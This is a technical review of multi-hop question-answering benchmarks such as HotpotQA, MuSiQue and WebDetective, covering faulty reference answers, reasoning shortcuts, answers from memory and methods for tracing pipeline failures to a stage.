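Faults in the benchmark caused 91% of the models' errors on the 250 HotpotQA questions. This figure excludes differences in wording, because GPT-4o had accepted answers equivalent to the reference. On the 184 questions that remained, four of the 24 model configurations made no mistakes, and the worst made ten. Most of these models are from 2024, so when a current model is given the paragraphs and gets a HotpotQA question wrong, the benchmark is more likely to be at fault than the model.

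The method can err in both directions. Reviewers checked only questions on which at least one model disagreed with the reference, so they would have missed an ambiguity that all the models resolved in the same way. They removed the questions they judged ambiguous, but some of these may have been answerable questions that models got wrong because they were hard, in which case 91% is too high.

The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, gives slightly later counts. Reviewers rejected 67 questions, confirmed the existing reference for 46 and revised it for 89. For the other 48, every model had agreed with the reference. Since only about six references were wrong, most of the 89 revisions must have added valid alternatives such as "Salma Hayek".

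#### MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA

In the audit of MuSiQue's training set, an alternative answer can come from a namesake, an attribute with several values, or a different level of detail. The 27.6% is therefore the rate of mismatches that could be unfair to a system, whatever their cause. The rate was 19.0% across all 49,938 questions that Zhang and colleagues processed. Excluding MuSiQue leaves a rate of about 13% for the other 30,000 questions, half from 2WikiMultihopQA and half from a single-hop collection.

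The audit cannot detect a completely wrong reference. If a search model never matched the reference in its 16 runs, the researchers discarded all of its answers, assuming the question was too hard for it. For about 13% of the questions, none of the 80 runs matched the reference. Some of these questions were surely hard, but if a reference depends on the wrong Atlanta, careful models would also miss it every time, and the audit would discard their correct answers.

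Faulty links also lower scores. When *ConRAG* restricted its test to MuSiQue questions with fully supported links, its three scores rose by 3.1 to 4.7 points, but they barely changed on 2WikiMultihopQA.

The 1.4% for 2WikiMultihopQA may be too low, since Mo and colleagues' judge found the needed fact absent far more often on that benchmark. InfoSeek, the picture benchmark, was similarly built from Wikidata facts with Wikipedia articles as evidence, and Ma and colleagues found that the article did not support the reference in about 22% of its questions. This was true of only about 1% of questions in E-VQA, another picture benchmark, whose questions came from the articles themselves.

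### DRBencher's human audit

Most audits count faults without sorting them by cause. Lee and colleagues sorted them in a human review of the 354 questions generated by DRBencher, a program that hides an entity behind clues and asks for a calculation about it. Reviewers saw each question with its answer, chain of facts, calculation code and the Wikipedia articles behind the clues, and checked whether the entity fitted the clues and whether the question was clear. They found 86 faulty questions, or 24%.

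| Cause | Questions | Where or how it arose |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or incorrect database value | 30 | 22 concerned company accounts, which change every quarter |
| Ambiguous description | 24 | The clues did not single out one entity |
| Claim that the language model overstated or invented | 19 | "Found in" an organism became "produced by" it |
| Misidentified entity | 9 | The recorded entity did not fit the clues |
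| Fact about a neighbouring entity | 4 | A mountain pass acquired its mountain range's border |

The 30 outdated or incorrect values are faulty references for the right entity, the 24 ambiguous descriptions fit several entities, and the nine misidentified entities are misplaced references. The last row of the table shows that a fact can also be misplaced when the entities don't share a name. Wikidata places the Nufenen Pass in the Lepontine Alps, which border the Uri Alps. The generator dropped the middle step and wrote that the pass itself borders the Uri Alps.

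Updating the database would repair many of these questions. Without the 30 database errors, the share of valid questions would rise from 76% to 84% overall and from 66% to 88% in finance. Ambiguous descriptions are harder to repair, because someone has to notice that another entity also fits.

Reviewers often disagreed about which questions were faulty. On the 159 questions that two people judged, they agreed 76.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.30, because two people accepting questions at random at the same rates would have agreed about two thirds of the time. An alpha below 0.667 is usually too low to rely on the labels as they stand, so the paper's first author reviewed every annotation and made the final decision. The count of 86 therefore depends heavily on the judgement of one person, who also helped build the generator.

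Of the 38 disagreements, 33 involved ambiguity or claims that the language model had overstated or invented, and only four involved outdated data. The count of 30 database errors is therefore probably more reliable than the count of 24 ambiguous descriptions. Sorting mismatches by hand has the same weakness, because two people can look up a date and agree, but may disagree on whether a clue is specific enough to rule out a second entity.

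#### Repairing the references

Ma and colleagues then repaired InfoSeek. Two language models searched the article for support, and the team removed a question if both models found none. Where the article contradicted the reference, a model replaced the reference with the article's value. The team also added missing details to vague questions, such as whether "how big" means height or width. They kept 81.7% of the 71,335 questions, and the repairs changed the ranking of some systems.

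Two people then answered 200 of the repaired questions using only the correct article. On average, they matched the repaired references 91.5% of the time.

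## Right answers that skip steps of the pipeline

Fixing a benchmark's reference answers makes mismatches easier to interpret, but it doesn't show whether a system followed every step to reach an answer that matches. A system can return "Miquette Giraudy" for the Green question without identifying the album and still get full marks on every score described so far.

### Three ways around a hop

The wording of a question can let a reader find the answer without following every step. One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to use the reserve to identify the bonobo, then find its old name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* that only one of the ten supplied paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can ignore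 the reserve and go straight to that paragraph.

Keywords can also let a system skip a step. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, give the example of a question asking which city is home to the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. The sentence that contains the answer, Delhi, also contains "hotel company" and "head office", so a system can find it by matching those words without identifying the family's company.

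Sometimes a single passage is enough to answer the question, whatever the other paragraphs contain. In another example that Min and colleagues discuss, the task is to name the American industrialist who founded Kaiser Ventures and is known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company has one founder, so the shipbuilding clue isn't needed to identify him.

The third way to skip steps is to answer from memory. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, asked three models to name Denis Villeneuve's latest film without giving them any documents. Two models with training data from 2023 answered *Dune* (2021), while one with data from 2024 correctly answered *Dune: Part Two*. The question therefore measured only the date of their training data. A model can skip a whole chain in the same way, for example by naming Namibia's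 second president without searching for the first because it has memorized them in order.

### Systems that cannot connect two facts

To find out how common the first two routes are, Min and colleagues built a system that could use only those routes. It used BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to read the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, it produced a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer, then returned the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest score. Although it never read two paragraphs together, its token F1 on HotpotQA was 67.1, when the best system on the public leaderboard had 69.8. Its F1 was still 52.1 when each question was cut to five words, starting from the question word.

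People can take these shortcuts too. Graduate students answered 200 bridge questions with a token F1 of 87.4 when they had all ten paragraphs. A second group, which did not see the gold paragraph for the other hop, scored 82.1.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both hops. Another 35 had a shortcut because the distractors were weak, as in the bonobo question, and 26 had redundant clues, as in the Kaiser question. Eight were ordinary single-hop questions, and 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers. Comparison questions were less open to shortcuts, since the one-paragraph system did little better than chance on those that clearly required two facts.

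The 35 questions with weak distractors might need both hops if a system had to search all of Wikipedia, which has many pages about animals. The one-paragraph system's F1 fell to 38.4 in that setting, but mostly because the search often failed to find the gold paragraphs. The bonobo article, for example, shares few words with a question that never mentions bonobos. When Min and colleagues added the gold paragraphs to 500 retrieved ones, F1 rose to 53.1, so the system could often answer from one paragraph even among hundreds of distractors.

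Chen and Durrett tested a model that scored each sentence separately and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It was right for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, against 5.4% for a random pick. Finding the sentence is easier than giving the answer, so this probably overstates what such a system could score. Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A model given only the question and the options chose correctly 68.0% of the time, and one also given the paragraphs did so 70.0% of the time. The wrong options were random entities from the paragraphs, so many of them were the wrong type of answer.

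These results show that a restricted system can score well, but not how far ordinary systems depend on shortcuts. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test that works on any system. It removes one supporting fact and records the system's answer, then restores that fact and repeats the process with the other. If the more confident of the two answers is correct, the system did not need to connect the facts. XLNet, a large language model of the time, had a token F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after discounting what it could get this way. A much simpler network kept about as many points, so XLNet's gain over it came mostly from shortcuts. However, a system that can answer without a fact may still use the fact when it has it.

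### Right answers beside wrong intermediate ones

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How...*, tested each hop separately. HotpotQA does not include sub-questions, so they used a model to split the questions, took the entity linking the two gold paragraphs as the answer to the first sub-question, and had people verify or correct 1,000 examples. They then tested three leading systems on each whole question and its two sub-questions.

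A system was asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective, and it correctly answered 1999. When asked separately to name the film, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It had probably found the year by matching the band's name.

The table gives results by exact match. The first four rows are percentages of all 1,000 questions, and the last two are percentages of those answered correctly.

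| | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question right | 58.1 | 63.1 | 53.2 |
| Whole question and both sub-questions right | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| Whole question right, only the first sub-question wrong | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| Whole question right, second sub-question wrong | 17.2 | 12.7 | 8.7 |
| Right answers with a failed sub-question | 60.4 | 50.4 | 49.8 |
| The same, with looser matching | 48.9 | 38.4 | 38.9 |

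Scored by exact match, the systems failed at least one step in 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions they answered correctly, depending on the system. The looser rule, which accepts "1986 to 2013" for "from 1986 to 2013", lowers that share by 11 or 12 percentage points.

The second sub-question has the same answer as the whole question, so a system that gets the whole question right but the second sub-question wrong has not obviously skipped a hop. It found the answer under one wording but not the other. The third row is a clearer sign of a shortcut, because there the system can answer the second hop when given the bridge entity but cannot find that entity itself. About three in ten right answers were of this kind. Some of these failures may also come from the wording, since the systems learned from long questions and the sub-questions are short.

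### How much a current model remembers

Those systems got their answers from the supplied paragraphs. With newer models, the main concern is that they answer from memory, which a closed-book test measures. Jenkins and colleagues ran one while testing GRASP, the system whose logs of failed runs they read. They gave Gemini 3 Flash 1,000 questions from each benchmark, with reasoning set to the minimum, first with no documents and then with various kinds of search. These are the exact-match scores, in percent.

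| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 39.5 | 39.6 | 17.8 |
| One search with the whole question | 57.2 | 36.1 | 26.6 |
| Self-Ask, one search per sub-question | 57.5 | 65.3 | 33.2 |
| GRASP | 63.1 | 73.7 | 50.5 |
| IRCoT with HippoRAG2 | 67.8 | 71.7 | 47.8 |

Some correct answers in the first row are guesses rather than recall. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA both contain comparison questions, and a guess between two named films is right half the time. Even so, up to 63% of GRASP's right answers on HotpotQA could be ones the model would have given without any pipeline, compared with at most 35% on MuSiQue.

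On 2WikiMultihopQA, the model did worse with one search than with no search. This is probably because a single search tends to return the passage for the first hop but not the second, and the model then answers from the retrieved text instead of from memory. Retrieval can replace a remembered right answer with a wrong one, so subtracting the closed-book score from the full score doesn't isolate the pipeline's contribution.

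Closed-book scores rise with the date of a model's training data. Lin and colleagues tested three Qwen models on film questions from a set built in March 2024. Accuracy was 24.4% for a model with data up to June 2023, 34.3% for one with data up to October 2023 and 43.9% for one with data up to mid-2024. Newer models are also better in general, which could explain part of the rise. Percentage gains in chatbot ratings mean little because the ratings have no natural zero, so the 6.7% gain that Lin and colleagues cite doesn't rule this out. The results on fast-changing facts are more convincing. On sports questions, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 27.4%, although the newest model was less than half the size of the other two.

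Agents that search the open web can also skip every hop if the benchmark's answer key is published on a page they can reach.

### Closing the shortcuts in the text

The simplest defence is to choose better distractors. Min and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's distractors with the eight paragraphs that their one-paragraph system scored highest, and the system's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining it on questions with the new distractors raised its F1 to 60.1. Either the system had learned different shortcuts, or enough of the old ones remained in the questions.

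To build MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues filtered out questions that models could answer with the bridge entity hidden. They tested the filtering with deliberately handicapped models, each trained on 20,000 questions from one benchmark and scored by token F1.

| What the model receives | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and one selected paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
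| All the paragraphs, but no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| The question, but no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, a model that was not shown the question still scored about 50%. MuSiQue is much harder to answer through shortcuts, in large part because of its filter. In a version built without the filter, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2.

How the builders split the questions between training and testing mattered even more. They made sure that no sub-question, answer or gold paragraph from the training set appeared in the test set. With a random split, the one-paragraph model scored 85.1 and the model given no question scored 69.5, presumably because many of the same facts had appeared in their training data.

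An even stricter test pairs each question with an unanswerable version that has the same wording. A system gets credit for a pair only if it correctly reports which version is answerable, and its score for the pair is then its score on that version. A model that sees only the question must give the same response to both versions, so it always fails, and its F1 was 0.0. The one-paragraph model's F1 fell from 35.7 to 2.3 on the test questions. Models that could use all the paragraphs also did worse, but they lost only 14 to 17 points.

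Pairing each answerable question with an unanswerable twin can't detect every answer from memory, because a system may correctly judge whether the paragraphs are sufficient and still answer the answerable version from memory.

### Facts the model has not seen

Filters that rely on a model not knowing the answer become less effective as newer models know more facts. In 2021, a model given only the question scored an F1 of 4.6 on MuSiQue, while Gemini 3 Flash scores 29.1 without documents. Several benchmarks therefore use facts that a model is unlikely to know.

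*MINTQA* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) contains multi-hop questions about new facts and about obscure ones. Retrievers also do worse on less famous entities, so a model may score lower on the questions about obscure facts because the search is harder, as well as because it can't answer from memory.

*MRKE* (2024) edits HotpotQA so that its questions depend on new facts, and adds sub-questions and intermediate answers. Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) explain in *PhantomWiki* that real facts are difficult to edit consistently. Moving Mozart's birth to 2025, for example, would contradict the statement in Beethoven's article that the two might have met in 1787.

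Lin and colleagues built HybridRAG-Bench from scientific papers that are newer than the models under test. Software extracts a graph of linked facts from the papers, and a language model writes questions that follow paths through the graph. People who checked 300 of the questions judged 92% of the reference answers correct. Seven models given a plain prompt and no documents still scored between 20% and 44%, although they should not have been able to recall the answers from training.

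Many of the right answers given without retrieval come from counterfactual questions, which change one element of a chain, such as the method a paper used, and ask how the outcome would differ. With no documents, DeepSeek V3.2 got 78% to 86% of these right, depending on the field, but only 26% to 30% of the ordinary multi-hop questions. A model can reason its way to a cautious reply about a hypothetical, and the LLM judge accepts it. A plain text search lowered accuracy on counterfactual questions to between 12% and 16%, so an average over all question types understates how much retrieval helps with the others.

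#### Invented worlds

Facts too recent for one model's training data will be in the next model's. Gong and colleagues avoid this problem by inventing the facts. PhantomWiki generates a population of fictional people with family trees, friends, jobs and hobbies, and writes a short article about each from fixed templates. A grammar produces nested questions, such as one about the nephew of a friend of David, and a logic program works out every correct answer. Generating a new world of 100,000 people takes about six minutes, so each test can use a new one.

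The tests used four models from 2024 and early 2025 and scored their lists of answers by F1. In a world of 50 people, where all the articles fit in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.7 with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. In a world of 5,000 people, the articles no longer fit, and GPT-4o scored 10.1 with a single search and 36.9 as an agent that searched repeatedly. The single-search methods could answer only one-step questions.

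Gong and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the design resists memorisation. It probably does, since a model cannot have memorised facts about newly invented people. A more serious problem for anyone studying a whole pipeline is that the design removes some of the difficulty. Every article states its facts in the same plain form ("The hobby of David is birdwatching"), so a system never has to decide whether "partner" means "spouse". In these experiments every person also had a unique name, which removes entity disambiguation, though the software can generate namesakes. A high score on PhantomWiki would therefore be weak evidence that a system can choose correctly between two albums called *Green*.

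### Discarding what the model already knows

A tester can also keep the real facts and drop every question that a model answers without documents. Jenkins and colleagues use a gentler version, which reduces the weight of such questions. They ask the model each question ten times without documents, take the fraction *r* of correct answers, and give the question the weight

$$w = -\log_2 r$$

A question that the model always gets right has a weight of 0, one that it gets right half the time has a weight of 1, and one that it gets right one time in ten has a weight of 3.3. These weights are used to calculate how much text each system processes per correct answer.

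One objection to this filtering is that the results depend on the model that did it. For DRBencher, swapping that model greatly changed how many questions survived. When Jenkins and colleagues recalculated their MuSiQue weights with Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Gemini, the values shifted but the ranking of the systems stayed the same. The stable ranking is reassuring, but they tested only one benchmark.

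Trivedi and colleagues similarly worried that MuSiQue might be hard only for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, because they had used transformers to filter its questions. They tested an older kind of network, which scored 13.6 on MuSiQue against 42.3 for a comparable transformer. The older network was also well behind on 2WikiMultihopQA (52.7 against 72.9), so the test rules out a large bias against transformers but not a small one.

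Filtering out questions that a model can answer from memory also raises the share of questions with wrong references. The model will rarely reproduce a wrong reference, so nearly all of those questions remain, while many with correct references are removed. If 2.4% of HotpotQA's references are wrong, as in the audit by Vendrow and colleagues, then dropping the 39.5% of questions that Gemini 3 Flash answers from memory would raise that share to about 4%. MuSiQue reduced this risk by first removing single-hop questions that no model could answer.

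### The best current scores

In the 2026 comparison by Jenkins and colleagues, IRCoT with HippoRAG2, which alternates written reasoning with searches of a graph of facts, had the highest exact match on HotpotQA, at 67.8% (token F1 80.7). GRASP had the highest on MuSiQue, at 50.5% (token F1 65.1). These scores are not overall records. The systems used Gemini 3 Flash with minimal reasoning, which is not the strongest model available, and they searched pools of about 10,000 passages instead of all of Wikipedia.

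Jenkins and colleagues call HotpotQA the least informative of their tests because it has shortcuts and because Gemini can answer so many of its questions from memory. It is also the test where GRASP came second. The memory argument applies equally to 2WikiMultihopQA, where GRASP came first, because the closed-book score there is just as high. Their argument about shortcuts is stronger, since one search with the whole question comes within 11 points of the best score on HotpotQA but falls 24 points short on MuSiQue.

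On HybridRAG-Bench, the newer set, EvoReasoner with DeepSeek V3.2 answered about 76% of questions correctly in both artificial intelligence and bioinformatics, as graded by an LLM. The best score in governance and policy was 69%. EvoReasoner searches both the papers and the graph of facts. Some of the same researchers created EvoReasoner and the benchmark, and they introduced EvoReasoner together with the tool that built the graph, so it may suit this test better than a rival would.

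## Tracing a failure to the stage that caused it

A pipeline can get almost half of its two-hop questions wrong even if no stage fails more than 15% of the time. Take an invented system that picks the right entity at 90% of hops. With the right entity, it fetches text stating the right attribute 85% of the time, and with that text it extracts the answer correctly 95% of the time. Its chances of completing one hop and two hops are

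$$0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.95 = 0.727, \qquad 0.727^2 = 0.528$$

Multiplying the three rates within a hop is safe because each rate is conditional on the earlier stages having worked. Squaring the result to cover both hops is safe only if the second hop is as easy as the first and a system that completes one hop is no more likely than usual to complete the other.

Neither assumption is realistic. In the tests by Mo and colleagues, the judge rated the fetched text sufficient far less often at the second hop than at the first. Hops of the same question also tend to be similarly difficult, since a question about an obscure album often leads to an obscure musician. The invented system would complete 72.7% of questions if its failures at the two hops always fell on the same questions, and about 45% if they never did.

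A shortcut or a remembered fact can lead to a correct answer even when a stage fails, so the product is also not the chance of a correct answer.

### Giving one stage the correct input

One way to find the weak stage is to replace its output with the correct one and rerun the rest of the pipeline. For the Green question, a researcher could give the system Steve Hillage's album and let it find the performer and his spouse. If doing this for many questions raises accuracy sharply, choosing the wrong entity was causing many of the errors.

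In the invented system, perfect entity choice would raise two-hop success from 52.8% to 65.2%, a gain of 12.4 points. Perfect retrieval of attributes would add 20.3 points and perfect extraction 5.7. These gains total 38.4 points, but the system fails on 47.2% of questions. In the other 8.8%, two or more kinds of stage fail. For example, if the system picks the wrong entity at the first hop and misreads a passage at the second, repairing either stage alone leaves the answer wrong.

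The size of the gain therefore depends on which other stages work. The table shows three ways to measure each stage's share of the same 47.2 points.

| Stage | Gain if only this stage becomes perfect | Gain if the other two are already perfect | Questions on which this stage fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 12.4 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| Attribute | 20.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| Extraction | 5.7 | 9.8 | 6.6 |

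All three columns rank the stages in the same order, so a team using any of them would choose to work on retrieval, but none of them gives the true share of failures that each stage caused.

Nahid and Rafiei replaced the evidence their system had selected with the gold evidence and gave only that to GPT-4o. Exact match rose by 10.6 points on HotpotQA and 12.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The system had lost 45.8 points on HotpotQA, so most of that loss must come from reading, scoring or faulty references.

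But researchers must choose what counts as perfect input to the reader. Passing on all ten of the paragraphs supplied with a HotpotQA question gives perfect recall, but GPT-4o scored 44.2% that way, ten points below its score with the incomplete selection. A researcher who replaced that selection with all ten paragraphs would conclude that retrieval was not a problem, and would miss the gain from also removing the distractors.

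Substitution also relies on the benchmark's record. Where MuSiQue has joined two different Atlantas, the "correct" input is the wrong town.

### Counting the first error or all of them

The alternative is to read the logs, which requires no new runs. Jenkins and colleagues did this for 50 failed GRASP runs. A reader can label an error in a log, but fixing that error might not have changed the answer. When a run has several errors, the reader also has to decide whether to record only the earliest or all of them.

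*π-CoT* (Wan, Gong and colleagues, 2025) did both. A language model translates each question into a query in Prolog, a logic-programming language. "Where did M. K. Muthu's father die?" becomes a request for the father of M. K. Muthu, followed by a request for that person's place of death. For each request, the system searches Wikipedia, has the model extract an answer and stores it as a Prolog fact. Finally, the model answers the original question with the passages and stored facts as context.

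Llama 3.3 70B answered 500 questions from each benchmark, and every answer that failed exact match counted as an error. The error categories were checked in a fixed order, and each error went into the first that applied. The results below are percentages of all questions.

| First category that applied | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query stopped because a stored fact was missing or did not match | 13.2 | 18.2 | 35.8 |
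| No gold passage fetched | 4.8 | 4.6 | 16.2 |
| Gold passage fetched, needed fact not extracted | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Right answer in a different form | 14.2 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Wrong answer for another reason | 20.0 | 15.2 | 21.2 |
| Formatting faults and other small categories | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| All errors | 58.0 | 50.6 | 84.8 |

By this count, failure to extract a fact from a gold passage accounts for 0.4% of the model's errors on 2WikiMultihopQA, or one question. When Wan and colleagues instead checked every error for every kind of failure, they found extraction failures in 36.4% of them, or about 92 questions.

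The order of the categories explains the gap. If the model fails to extract a fact, the Prolog query that needs it stops. Stopped queries come higher on the list, so the failure counts as a stopped query even though an extraction error caused it. For 2WikiMultihopQA, the stopped-query category contains 91 questions, and adding the one remaining question gives 92. The match suggests that the two labels may describe nearly the same set of failures, though the paper does not list the overlap.

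Counting every failure can overstate how many repairs a pipeline needs. A wrong entity at the first hop can cause an irrelevant search and a useless extraction at the second, and these count as three failures even though one repair might have been enough. The failure percentages also overlap, so they can't be read as shares of a total.

To find out why queries stopped, Wan and colleagues checked whether the search had fetched the gold passages. On 2WikiMultihopQA, queries stopped for 70% of the questions whose gold passages were missing and 17% of those whose gold passages were present. On MuSiQue the figures were 53% and 34%. Better retrieval would probably prevent many of the stopped queries on 2WikiMultihopQA, but on MuSiQue queries stopped for about a third of the questions even with the gold passages, perhaps partly because some of those passages don't state the needed fact.

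The gold labels also cause errors. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the system answered 25 questions correctly without fetching any gold passage, but in 24 of these cases the answer's words were in passages from other articles. Someone reading the logs and relying on the labels would attribute all 25 answers to guessing or memory, although most of these runs probably found their evidence elsewhere.

### Planting a fault and asking where it is

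Nobody knows the true cause of an ordinary failure, so researchers can't check whether a label naming the cause is right. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) solve this by corrupting one hop of a run that an agent completed correctly. For example, they empty its search results, replace them with off-topic documents or add a false claim. They then let the agent continue, and if its final answer is wrong, they test whether each diagnostic method identifies the corrupted hop.

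The main test used Claude Haiku 4.5 on three-hop MuSiQue questions. The agent still answered correctly in 82% to 84% of the corrupted runs, usually because a later search made up for the damage. The table gives the percentage of the 100 failed runs in which each method identified the correct hop.

| Method | Fault at hop 1 (43 runs) | Fault at hop 2 (36 runs) | Fault at hop 3 (21 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
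| First hop whose text lacks the final answer | 91 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM judge reading the log | 26 | 25 | 43 |
| Repairing one hop and keeping the rest of the log | 51 | 25 | 48 |

The method in the top row, adapted from Doctor-RAG, is an extreme form of attributing failure to the first error. It scores well on first-hop faults only because it attributes nearly every failure to the first hop, whose text seldom contains the answer to the whole question.

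The other two methods do little better than guessing, since a random pick among three hops would be right a third of the time. They were also given the reference answer, which a company diagnosing its own system usually wouldn't have.

Repairing one hop is a form of substitution, and its main weakness in a chain is that it can identify the wrong hop as the cause of a failure. Suppose a fault at the first hop makes the agent search for the wrong person from then on. If the researcher repairs the first hop but keeps the later passages, those passages are still about the wrong person and the answer stays wrong, so the first hop doesn't appear to be the cause. Repairing the last hop, however, may retrieve the answer directly and make that hop appear to be the cause.

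Pothuru and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of repairing a hop and letting the agent redo everything after it. They used subtler faults, changing one fact in an otherwise relevant passage. This method found 92% of the faults at the first hop but only 14% of those at the second, compared with 59% at the second hop when the rest of the log was kept. The method tests the earliest hop first and stops at the first repair that works. When the fault is at the second hop, repairing the first makes the agent search a clean collection again, which removes the planted fault. The method then wrongly identifies the first hop as the cause, which probably accounts for much of the drop.

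In one example, the agent had to name the president of a country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the country where Satyo Husodo was born. It had correctly gone from Indonesia to East Timor to Francisco Guterres. The researchers then replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the second hop's text, and the agent finally reported that it had not found the president's name. The judge traced the failure to the third hop, and the rerun method and the coverage rule traced it to the first. Only the repair that kept the rest of the log traced it to the second hop, where the text had been changed.

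Among runs with a changed fact and at least one later search, the false text appeared in a later query only 6% of the time. More often, the agent went off course without repeating the false text, so someone reading the logs would have no wrong name to follow from hop to hop.

The samples are small, and the study has no control in which the agent continues from an uncorrupted log, so some of the failures may come from chance variation between runs rather than the planted fault. The failures at different hops also come from largely different questions, which may explain part of the differences between the columns.

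### WebDetective: separating search from use of evidence

*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) introduces WebDetective, a benchmark designed to diagnose failures. It puts an agent in a controlled copy of Wikipedia and records every page the agent opens. Its 200 questions don't spell out the chain of facts leading to the answer. One asks only for the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes. The agent has to discover the route through his brother, the brother's stepmother and her husband, which a conventional multi-hop question would state.

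Masking keeps the agent on that route by hiding each name in the chain everywhere except on the page before it. The agent can find Kane's brother Chad only on Kane's page, Chad's stepmother Nicole only on Chad's page, and her husband Graham only on Nicole's page. A keyword search for Kane's father therefore can't find the answer.

The builders started from single-hop questions, removed the direct link between the starting page and the answer, and used software to find the shortest remaining path. They kept a question if the model Qwen3-235B failed it from memory, answered it correctly with all the evidence, and failed again when any one piece was missing. Two researchers then reviewed about 450 of these questions and kept 200. Of those, 55% have two hops and 31% have three.

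The Kane Cornes chain is not strictly valid. The stepmother of a man's brother is usually married to the man's father, but not if the brothers have different fathers. A cautious agent could reasonably decline to answer, but it would lose marks for doing so.

#### The formulas

The scorer first checks whether the agent had sufficient knowledge for each question. It counts a link in the chain as known if the agent opened the page that states it. For any other link, it tests the model's memory with a prompt such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". The agent also counts as having sufficient knowledge if a judge model can answer the question from the pages the agent visited on some other route.

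Let *S* be the questions for which the agent had sufficient knowledge and *I* the rest. Let *A* be the questions it tried to answer, $A_c$ those it answered correctly, *D* those it declined, and *N* the total. Its use of evidence has a precision and a recall:

$$P_{\text{use}} = \frac{|A_c \cap S|}{|A|}, \qquad R_{\text{use}} = \frac{|A_c \cap S|}{|S|}$$

So does its refusal:

$$P_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{|D \cap I|}{|D|}, \qquad R_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{|D \cap I|}{|I|}$$

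Each pair gives an F1 in the usual way, and the generation score combines the two:

$$\text{Generation score} = \frac{F_1^{\text{use}} + F_1^{\text{refuse}}}{2} \times \frac{|S|}{N}$$

Without the last factor, an agent could search very little, decline to answer nearly every question and still score well on refusal. For OpenAI's o3-Pro, the calculation is (49.40 + 9.37) / 2 × 0.71 = 20.86.

#### Results for 25 models

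The paper tested 25 models from 2025, each with up to 40 tool calls and 32,000 tokens of context. Here are eight of them, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Sufficient knowledge | Use of evidence (F1) | Refusal (F1) | Generation score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0 | 49.4 | 9.4 | 20.9 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 49.6 | 8.9 | 23.2 | 50.5 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 34.7 | 50.5 |
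| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0 | 48.5 | 28.6 | 28.5 | 44.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0 | 10.7 | 23.6 | 2.8 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.5 | 24.2 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.5 | 15.6 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 20.0 |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 54.5 | 19.5 | 54.0 | 20.0 | 13.5 |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-235B had sufficient knowledge almost equally often, but Claude answered twice as many questions correctly, so a better search tool would probably do little for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5 and Grok-4 tied on correct answers, but Grok-4 was far better at declining when it lacked the evidence. o3-Pro's lead over GPT-5 is less meaningful, because with 200 questions, each score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

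GPT-OSS-120B answered 24% of the questions correctly but had sufficient knowledge for only 16%, so at least a third of its correct answers came from guesses, partial memory or routes that the scorer missed.

When a model has sufficient knowledge and still fails, a further test repeats the question with only the relevant pages the model had visited. If it now succeeds, irrelevant material from its search had led it astray. If it fails again, the paper calls the failure forgetting, because the model can't combine those pages with facts it had supplied when asked directly. For GPT-5, the paper reports 32.9% led astray and 17.7% forgetting. It defines both as shares of the failures, but then they should add up to 100%. They are probably shares of the 158 questions for which GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge, since they correspond exactly to 52 and 28 of those questions.

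On that reading, GPT-5 used its knowledge successfully on about 78 questions, so about 23 of its 101 correct answers came without sufficient knowledge. On average across the models, forgetting was more common than being led astray, but it was less common for GPT-5, o3-Pro, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

The direct memory test probably applies the label "sufficient knowledge" too generously. The prompt about Kane's brother already reveals that the brother matters, which is the hard part of the problem. A model may complete the sentence easily but never think to ask about a brother when the question is about a father. The scorer would classify this failure as poor use of evidence, although it could just as well be a planning error.

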